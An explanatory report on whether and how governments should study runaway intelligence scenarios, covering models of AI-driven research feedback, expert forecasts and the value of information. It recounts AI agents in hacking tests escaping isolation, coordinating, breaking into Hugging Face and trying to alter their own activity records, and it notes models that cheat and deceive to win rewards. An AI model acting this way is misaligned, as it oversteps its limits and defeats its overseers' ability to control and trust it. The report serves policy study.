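# Should governments and researchers study runaway intelligence scenarios, and how?

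## What is a runaway intelligence scenario, and who first asked that it be studied?

A runaway intelligence scenario is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve quickly, largely through their own work, and people lose control of the result. This has not happened. Mathematicians and computer scientists began writing about the possibility in the middle of the twentieth century, and a panel of AI researchers that considered it in 2009 doubted that it would happen. The issue has since become more practical because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now aim to have AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This change is known as AI R&D automation.

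A runaway intelligence scenario, or "runaway scenario" for short, combines an intelligence explosion with loss of control. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people either cannot regain it or can do so only at extreme cost. Either event can happen without the other.

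Suppose that a company's AI systems take over all of its research, and within six months it has models that would otherwise have taken five years. Its engineers can still inspect the systems, correct them and switch them off. This is an intelligence explosion with control intact, and it might be welcome. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. But it might also lead to a disaster caused by human conflict, even if nobody loses control of the AI. They describe a state that turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who threaten to strike first because they foresee this.

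Developers can also lose some control of AI systems while AI progress continues at its ordinary pace. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were taking tests of hacking skill inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The episode fell short of loss of control in the sense used here, which would have required the agents to keep running somewhere their operators could not reach. The paper treats that as a possibility for more capable systems.

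An intelligence explosion and a loss of control are separate events, but they are not independent. An explosion would leave less time to notice and repair faults. It would also push people out of the research, so they would lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could corrupt the training of its successors. The probability of the runaway scenario is the probability of an explosion multiplied by the probability of losing control *given* an explosion. The second probability may be much higher than the chance of losing control at today's pace. Evidence that an explosion is unlikely lowers the probability of the runaway scenario, but it doesn't change the risk of losing control without an explosion.

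### Fast and slow routes

The speed of an explosion would depend on what the AI systems were improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops with different delays. In the software loop, AI systems devise better training methods, produce better data and find better ways of using a finished model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improving a model that is already trained takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but building up a stock of the new chips takes longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year, which suggests that manufacturers would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.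 In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and building a new factory takes years.

Automation would probably arrive in the same order. AI companies can observe their own workflows directly and generate the data they need to automate their own staff's work. By contrast, much expertise in chip design passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and factory work needs advanced robots, which have developed slowly. A software explosion would therefore come first, if it came at all, and could be the most sudden. If the software loop proves too weak to sustain itself, a slower explosion could still follow later through better chips or more factories.

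The countries involved would depend on the route. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to begin most likely in the United States, with power in the hands of the few who own the chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed new chip technology would involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed factories might heavily involve China and the Gulf states. The route would also affect a government's chance of seeing an explosion coming. New mines and factories are hard to hide, but Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders being able to see it.

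People could also lose control of AI slowly. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the founding memo of a long-running Stanford University study of AI, describes both a "slow, insidious course of refinement" and a faster evolution towards a "singularity", the popular name for a point at which machine intelligence surpasses that of its makers. The slow course is not a runaway scenario, which by definition requires rapid growth, but a government that watched only for sudden jumps would miss it.

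### Examining, preparing and restricting

A government that hears about the scenario could study how likely it is, how it might come about and what signs would precede it. It could also plan what officials would do if those signs appeared, or restrict the development of AI.

Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider measures of three very different kinds. Governments could learn more by requiring companies to report figures such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. They could prepare by writing and maintaining emergency plans, including plans for a loss of control. They could also restrict development by limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. A reporting rule takes some staff time but yields information even if no intelligence explosion occurs. A limit on capabilities delays useful products whether or not the danger is real,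 and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

Someone can support one of these without supporting the next. A sceptic may want an examination because she expects it to show that the scenario cannot happen. An emergency planner may write a plan for an event he thinks improbable and still oppose any limit on research. The later steps may depend on the earlier ones, though, because nobody can enforce a limit on the growth of capabilities without a way to measure that growth.

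These categories overlap a little. Compulsory reporting is a way to find things out, but it also binds companies. A power to pause certain work in a data centre, another option in the paper, counts as preparation until an official uses it. Still, the distinction is clear enough to sort most positions. It also helps in reading the history, because the experts who first asked for research on the scenario mostly thought it would not happen and did not want to restrict anything.

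### From Good's essay to the 2009 panel

Fear of losing control of intelligent machines is older than the computer: Horvitz counts more than a hundred years of it. The idea of an explosion is younger. Chan and colleagues cite Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in the mid-1960s as early sources for the thought that machines might design ever better successors. Good's essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the name and a compact argument, which Davidson and colleagues quote. It goes as follows:

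1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth requires a further condition, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. According to Davidson and colleagues, progress accelerates if doubling the research effort that goes into the loop more than doubles its output. If the return is smaller, automation speeds up progress at first, but progress then slows. So "unquestionably" was too strong, and measurements are needed to determine whether the condition holds.

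Good's machine outdoes everyone at everything, which is also more than the loop needs to start. It could start with AI systems that are good at AI research but still poor at many other things. Chan and colleagues suspect that companies may automate AI research before most other kinds of work, since nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often easy to score, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

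In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft computer scientist and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. They worked remotely in three subgroups for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. One subgroup, on "Pace, Concerns, Control", reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control.

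The panel's members still felt that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex computer system might do. Some also recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to classify accelerating intelligences. The chairs wrote that such technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely these events were and what risks they carried. This is an early request, perhaps the first from a body of experts, for research on the intelligence explosion itself.

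The same subgroup also suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, share the reasons for their own comfort, and turn attention back to nearer problems. This reassurance was premature if research had yet to establish how likely an explosion was. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and did not explain why the scientists were comfortable. The closest they came was a comparison with 1975, when molecular biologists met at Asilomar, soon after a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, because their techniques for altering genetic material were advancing so fast. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. That was a fair reason not to hurry in 2009, but it did not show that an explosion was impossible, and it held only while the pace stayed the same.

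### The One Hundred Year Study

Many of the panel's questions were too large for one study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in June 2014. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, launched that December (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel to report on how AI is advancing and affecting society.

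Horvitz's memo lists loss of control among eighteen sample topics for the study, which range from privacy to neuroscience. He noted that some people had speculated that superintelligences (AI systems far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) might act against human wishes and threaten humanity. He asked whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and which research would help with a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He left these questions open, but elsewhere in the memo he judged that the harm from delaying the use of beneficial AI would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about it.

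Horvitz wrote that anxieties about runaway intelligence need attention "even if they are unwarranted". A study could reduce them either by showing that the feared outcome is infeasible or by finding measures that make it less likely. He also saw study partly as a way to protect AI research from needless restriction, and asked how anxiety about loss of control, which some considered premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down research that would benefit people.

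Sceptics can accept this argument without conceding that the danger is real, which is its great advantage in a divided field. Its weakness is that calming people is different from finding out the truth. Good public relations could calm people without anyone checking whether the calm was justified. Answering Horvitz's own questions requires investigating whether an outcome is possible, and researchers may find that it is.

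The standing committee gave its first panel a narrower task. The panel's seventeen experts looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city over the following fifteen years, and the committee excluded military uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel's report for AI100, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The experts argued that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to in the near future, and that each application of AI still took years of specialised work. They thought a race of superhuman robots was "probably" not even possible. They also feared that public suspicion would slow AI down or drive it underground, and so hamper the work that would make it safe.

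The word "imminent" limits that finding. The panel looked only as far as 2030, so it could say little about later decades, and the scenario in Horvitz's questions had no date. One of the panel's supporting reasons is also already out of date, because single general-purpose models now write software, solve mathematical problems and hold conversations without being built separately over years for each use.

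The second panel's 2021 report was titled *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, according to *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a paper on priorities for AI research and policy. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) emphasised the present in an announcement titled *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*. It said that the field had reached a turning point and that people had to attend to the everyday uses of AI and to its abuse.

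A third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which also mentions the Hugging Face break-in, says that the report is 127 pages long and that Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led the panel. The tone had changed since 2009, when the AAAI panel named science-fiction writers among those who dwelt too much on radical outcomes. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists twelve main conclusions, including that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

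Another of the twelve conclusions is that few people, even five years earlier, had predicted where AI would stand in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice of a talk that Wooldridge gave on the report, asks why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far AI would get through scaling, the use of ever more computing power and data. Their underestimate is a reason to give less weight to experts' reassurances, which were a large part of what the 2009 and 2016 panels offered on this question. It is not evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, since it concerned only ordinary progress.

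Horvitz's own view had changed by September 2026, when he co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. His twenty-one co-authors included Sheila McIlraith, whom AI100 names as chair of its standing committee, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists and policy researchers from universities, institutes and companies. They call preparation for an intelligence explosion "an urgent priority" and want heads of government, among others, to take it up. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had contrasted AI's unhurried progress with the urgency of 1975, but the new paper begins with the observation that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Some of the co-authors work for those companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so they see the evidence up close but also have a stake in how governments respond.

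The paper does not predict that an explosion will happen, and it repeatedly stresses uncertainty. In a note on how governments might detect the start of an intelligence explosion, it says that defining one precisely "is tricky and remains an area for future work". Some members of the AAAI panel had asked for that work seventeen years earlier.

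## How likely is it, and is "low probability" still the right description?

Nobody has measured the probability of a runaway scenario as a whole. Researchers have instead studied its parts: whether AI systems can take over AI research, whether progress would then speed up or fade, and whether people would lose control if it sped up. Since 2025 they have gathered a good deal of evidence on automation and made a few rough measurements relevant to the speed of progress. They have arguments about loss of control and a small number of incidents.

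### The loop and its frictions

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, the fastest of the routes to an explosion. Spelled out, the loop they describe runs like this:

1. AI systems become able to do part of the work of AI researchers.
2. A company runs many copies of them, so its research workforce grows.
3. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, data and training methods sooner than people alone would have.
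4. The company uses these finds to build AI systems that are more capable or cheaper to run.
5. The new systems join the workforce, and the cycle repeats from a higher level.

The growth in the second step could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems.

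This kind of feedback already exists in chip design, where engineers use better chips to run better tools for designing chips. That loop has never run away, perhaps because people still do much of the work. In AI research, people's share of the work could shrink towards nothing, and each advance in software would then speed up more of the process.

Diminishing returns and limited compute both work against the loop. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries come first. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work. Researchers need compute, the processing power of large stocks of chips, to test their ideas, and a software explosion would have to run on roughly the chips a company already had.

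Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming by having a model make many attempts, checking with a program which ones succeed, and training the model on the results. This method suits AI research, since an agent can change a training procedure and quickly see whether the change helps. It is less suited to biology, where experiments on living things are slow, costly and noisy.

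Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If a tenth of the work needs a person and AI systems do the rest instantly, research goes only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Finally, some steps take time, especially training a leading model, which takes months, although developers can find ways to train the next one with less computation.

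### A model of the loop

To see how these forces balance, Chan and colleagues borrow a formula that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The formula leaves out limits on compute and data.

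Once AI systems do all the research, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If the improvement goes into more capable systems instead, Chan and colleagues assume that effective effort still rises in proportion, and admit that the assumption is "potentially questionable". In both cases E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate of software quality becomes

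(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. Even in the best case, r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits what any computer can do.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software efficiency takes to double today. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

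The two exponents are averages of estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which also examines what happens when compute is scarce. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. With that share, a standard economic formula for combining compute with labour implies that holding compute fixed cuts r to a third of its previous value. In the same example, λ falls from 1.40 to 0.47 and r falls to 0.46, so each doubling takes about 1.46 times as long as the one before.

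| Doubling of software quality | Months, if only labour matters (r ≈ 1.39) | Months, if fixed compute also limits progress (r ≈ 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Third | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 91 |
| All nine together | about 17 | about 280 |

The same data therefore yield an explosion in a year and a half or a slowdown that lasts more than 23 years, depending only on the role assumed for compute. Both columns simplify by starting at today's pace, which leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers join thousands of human ones. They also hold the stock of chips fixed, but companies keep buying more, so progress in the slower case would depend on new chips rather than stall altogether.

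### How far to trust the estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill used counts of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared their growth with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten if the model is sound, are much wider. Two of them, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, include values below 1, while the interval for language models is 1.069 to 3.212. If compute cuts r to a third of its value, all the central estimates fall below 1, and only the top of the highest interval stays above 1.

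An average λ of 1.40 is a little surprising. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. This matters less than it might seem, because with λ = 1 and the same r, progress would still become ten times faster in about 23 months.

The true r could be lower than the estimates. Companies used rapidly growing amounts of compute over the period studied, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to better software may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also suggests that much of what is called algorithmic progress may really be better data. The model may also break down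 at the scale of an explosion. Economists tested it on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it has no limit on how much research can go on at once, so in the model an infinite number of researchers would produce infinite progress almost immediately.

Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and Epoch AI considers some earlier figures for software progress too conservative. Academic research also contributes to the companies' products. Its staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so counting it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. Finally, many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, in which case smarter AI systems would add more to research than a head count can measure.

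Whether compute would limit an intelligence explosion remains the largest unknown. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used differences in relative prices to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes those findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones.

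A real compute limit would not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which labour can only partly replace compute. With one value of the formula's key parameter, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

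### How much AI companies have automated

All of these calculations start from full automation, which no company has reached. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said of fully autonomous self-improvement, "We are not there yet," and added that it is not inevitable.

Partial automation has advanced quickly. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. The companies chose, calculated and published these measures themselves, and outsiders lack the data to reproduce them.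 The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of research it does, because routine programs can be long while the idea behind an experiment can take one line.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time it would take a person. In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and the best systems can now do some that take hours to days. On METR's broader measure, task length doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every three months since. If that trend continued, AI systems could complete projects that take a person months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative and list weaknesses that the trend doesn't capture. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's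 GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and a software explosion requires it. Their test multiplies three quantities:

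- how much faster software improves when research effort grows,
- how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable,
- how much more capable AI systems become when software improves.

If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

They put the first quantity at about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. On past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to keep itself going, those 4.5 points would therefore have to double the effective research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

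The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently estimated that AI made them about four times faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Meeting the 15 per cent threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

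The fourfold figure is the engineers' own guess, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4 per cent per index point. People can misjudge these gains badly. An earlier trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. On the other hand, 9 per cent per point is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may be worth more than the first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

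In a follow-up note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The finding supports the modest conclusion that the loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026 and getting stronger.

Crossing the threshold might also produce less than an explosion. AI systems may improve only the parts of training that are easy to measure, and those parts can reach a limit. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double that efficiency. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI systems learned to improve the other parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in fields such as programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer, more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration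 would still include AI research and hacking, two of the skills that matter most to the risk of losing control of AI.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about compute. Many of the researchers evidently thought an explosion was doubtful but still worth worrying about.

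The sample was small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who agree to talk about a subject for up to an hour probably take it more seriously than those who decline. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model sorted some of the answers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many researchers hold each view.

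Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, people at the companies pointed to objections they had seen turn out wrong. Academics had seen decades of failed promises, and sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress. One participant said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Because both groups face such pressures, their confidence is weak evidence without the arguments behind it.

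Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that this skill is hard to teach to a machine because nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field. Anthropic has some evidence on choosing the next step in a research project, a much smaller skill than founding a new approach. When it compared AI and human decisions during research, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

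Outside the interviews, Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the bottlenecks in developing and deploying AI "structural, not incidental", and argues that faster model development would not remove them. The newsletter Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts gradual gains in reliability across many tasks, without systems so intelligent that they transform whole fields. AI's progress in mathematics has since challenged that prediction. Political opposition could also slow development. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These are good reasons to expect friction, but they don't establish how much there will be, so they are stronger arguments against being certain of an intelligence explosion than against its possibility.

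METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. A tripling is much milder than the tenfold speed-up in the worked example, but the participants answered in August 2025, before most of the automation described above.

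*Introducing LEAP* describes a larger project, the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. Steady progress could also produce major effects by then, so this is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion. In a later round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute asked about separate parts of an explosion, with questions on AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure construction.

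People closer to the companies give higher figures. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. His forecast is about automation, and whether progress would then explode depends on r.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, went furthest. In lectures in November 2026, he described a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. By this he meant that they would make the decisions that matter on Earth and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was lower, because he did not expect them to take the fastest path. He also said that no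 quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any such number. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke for himself. His figure is an informed personal judgement, and other informed people have reached very different ones.

### Losing control, given an explosion

Even if all the estimates of r are right, people might still keep control. Estimating the probability of losing control given an explosion requires separate evidence, and there is much less evidence about that than about r.

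Christiano's case for a high probability begins with how AI models are trained. Developers reward models for high scores, and the models increasingly cheat and deceive to get them. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Chan and colleagues add that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI to supervise other AI systems. An intelligence explosion would make this problem more serious, because people could not follow such fast research without AI help. On the other hand, automated researchers could work on safety as well as capabilities, and AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields first, which would give people time to react.

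The only direct observations come from incidents in 2026. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also published reports on AI agents that misbehaved during tests of hacking skill. Together, these cases show that current AI agents sometimes act outside the limits their operators set, that large numbers of them can coordinate, and that some try to hide what they did. They also show that a company can wrongly believe it has isolated its agents.

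These incidents do not establish that AI agents want lasting power. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim at full control. The agents were also taking hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to what their operators had asked for. Ordinary research work might lead to such behaviour less often. Nobody can calculate a rate from a handful of incidents without knowing how many similar runs passed without trouble.

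The cases also provide no evidence about the effect of speed. People investigated them afterwards, at a human pace, while the AI systems involved stayed at roughly the same level of ability. In an explosion, more capable successors might be running before the investigation had finished. The incidents make it harder to argue that loss of control given an explosion is very unlikely, but they are not enough to tell whether the probability is 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

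### Low probability of what, and by when?

"Low probability" is still a fair description of an intelligence explosion within the next year. According to the best available calibration, the loop of AI improving AI does not yet sustain itself, and even by Anthropic's own figures, people closely direct most of the company's research. But the calibration is too imprecise to justify calling the chance negligible.

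"Low probability" is no longer the right description of an intelligence explosion by about 2030. Forecasters gave a milder acceleration an 8 to 20 per cent chance before most of the recent automation had happened. The central estimates of r are above 1 without an adjustment for compute and below 1 with it, and nobody yet knows how large the adjustment should be. It is reasonable to think an explosion in this period is less likely than not, but much harder to defend the position of the 2009 panel, some of whose members wanted scientists to reassure the public that one was unlikely.

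The full runaway scenario is less likely than an intelligence explosion alone, because it also requires people to lose control. If the chance of an explosion by 2030 is 20 per cent, then a 5 per cent chance of losing control after it makes the runaway scenario 1 per cent likely, and a 50 per cent chance makes it 10 per cent likely. The scenario may well be improbable, but that judgment depends heavily on the chance of losing control, which nobody has measured.

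The case for calling the probability "low" is even weaker over several decades. If a shortage of compute blocked a software explosion in 2028, an intelligence explosion could still happen more slowly through progress in chips and factories. Slower growth would give people more time to keep control, so the chance of a runaway would not necessarily rise as much as the chance of an explosion.

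## Is it reasonable to study a scenario whose probability nobody knows?

Governments spend money on some dangers whose probability they cannot state, and they ignore many others. The case for putting the runaway scenario in the first group combines five claims:

1. The harm would be very large.
2. The probability is not negligible.
3. A study could change what someone decides.
4. A study costs little compared with what it could save.
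5. Waiting for clearer evidence may forfeit the chance to act.

All five conditions have to hold, at least roughly. Even an enormous harm isn't worth researching if no finding could lead to action, and a cheap study of a real danger does no good if its results arrive too late.

### Harm, probability and cost

People might never regain control, so they could not count on learning from the first loss and doing better next time. Nobody knows how bad life would be afterwards. AI systems might kill everyone, or they might run most things and leave people fairly comfortable. Even someone who finds the worst outcomes far-fetched can accept that the harm would be large compared with the cost of a study, since a disaster on the scale of a pandemic would be enough.

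The claim about probability is weaker, because the illustrative range of 1 to 10 per cent by 2030 rests partly on guesswork and "negligible" has no fixed meaning. A one-in-a-thousand chance may justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one.

The direct costs of study are modest: salaries, some compute, and staff time at the companies that supply data. The 2009 AAAI panel needed a few months of remote work and one meeting. A full account would also have to include possible side effects of the research, such as needless alarm.

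### What a study is worth

Economists judge a study by its value of information, which is how much it lowers a decision-maker's expected loss. The expected loss is the average loss across all possible cases, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous explosion is coming. If it comes and nobody has prepared, the loss is 100, in whatever unit one likes. Preparation costs 1 and halves the loss. The government can choose straight away:

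- If it does nothing, its expected loss is 1% × 100 = 1.
- If it prepares, it pays 1 for certain and still has a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, so its expected loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Preparing now would not reduce the government's expected loss, but studying the danger first could. If a study could reveal for certain whether the danger was real, the government would prepare only in the 1 per cent of cases where it was, with a loss of 51 in each. Its expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.51, so perfect information is worth 0.49, almost half of the original expected loss.

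Real studies make mistakes. Take one that detects the danger 80 per cent of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It raises an alarm in 0.8 + 9.9 = 10.7 per cent of all cases. After an alarm, the probability of danger is 0.8/10.7, or about 7.5 per cent. That is enough to act on, because preparation costs 1 and saves 50, so it pays whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. If the government prepares after an alarm and otherwise does nothing, its expected loss is

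0.107 × 1 (preparation) + 0.008 × 50 (danger detected) + 0.002 × 100 (danger missed) = 0.707.

The study is worth 1 − 0.707, or about 0.29, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

The calculation starts from a probability of 1 per cent, which is exactly the kind of number that nobody knows. Other starting points give these results:

| Probability of danger | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect study |
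|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 2% | Either | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 5% | Prepare | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 10% | Prepare | 0.90 | 0 |

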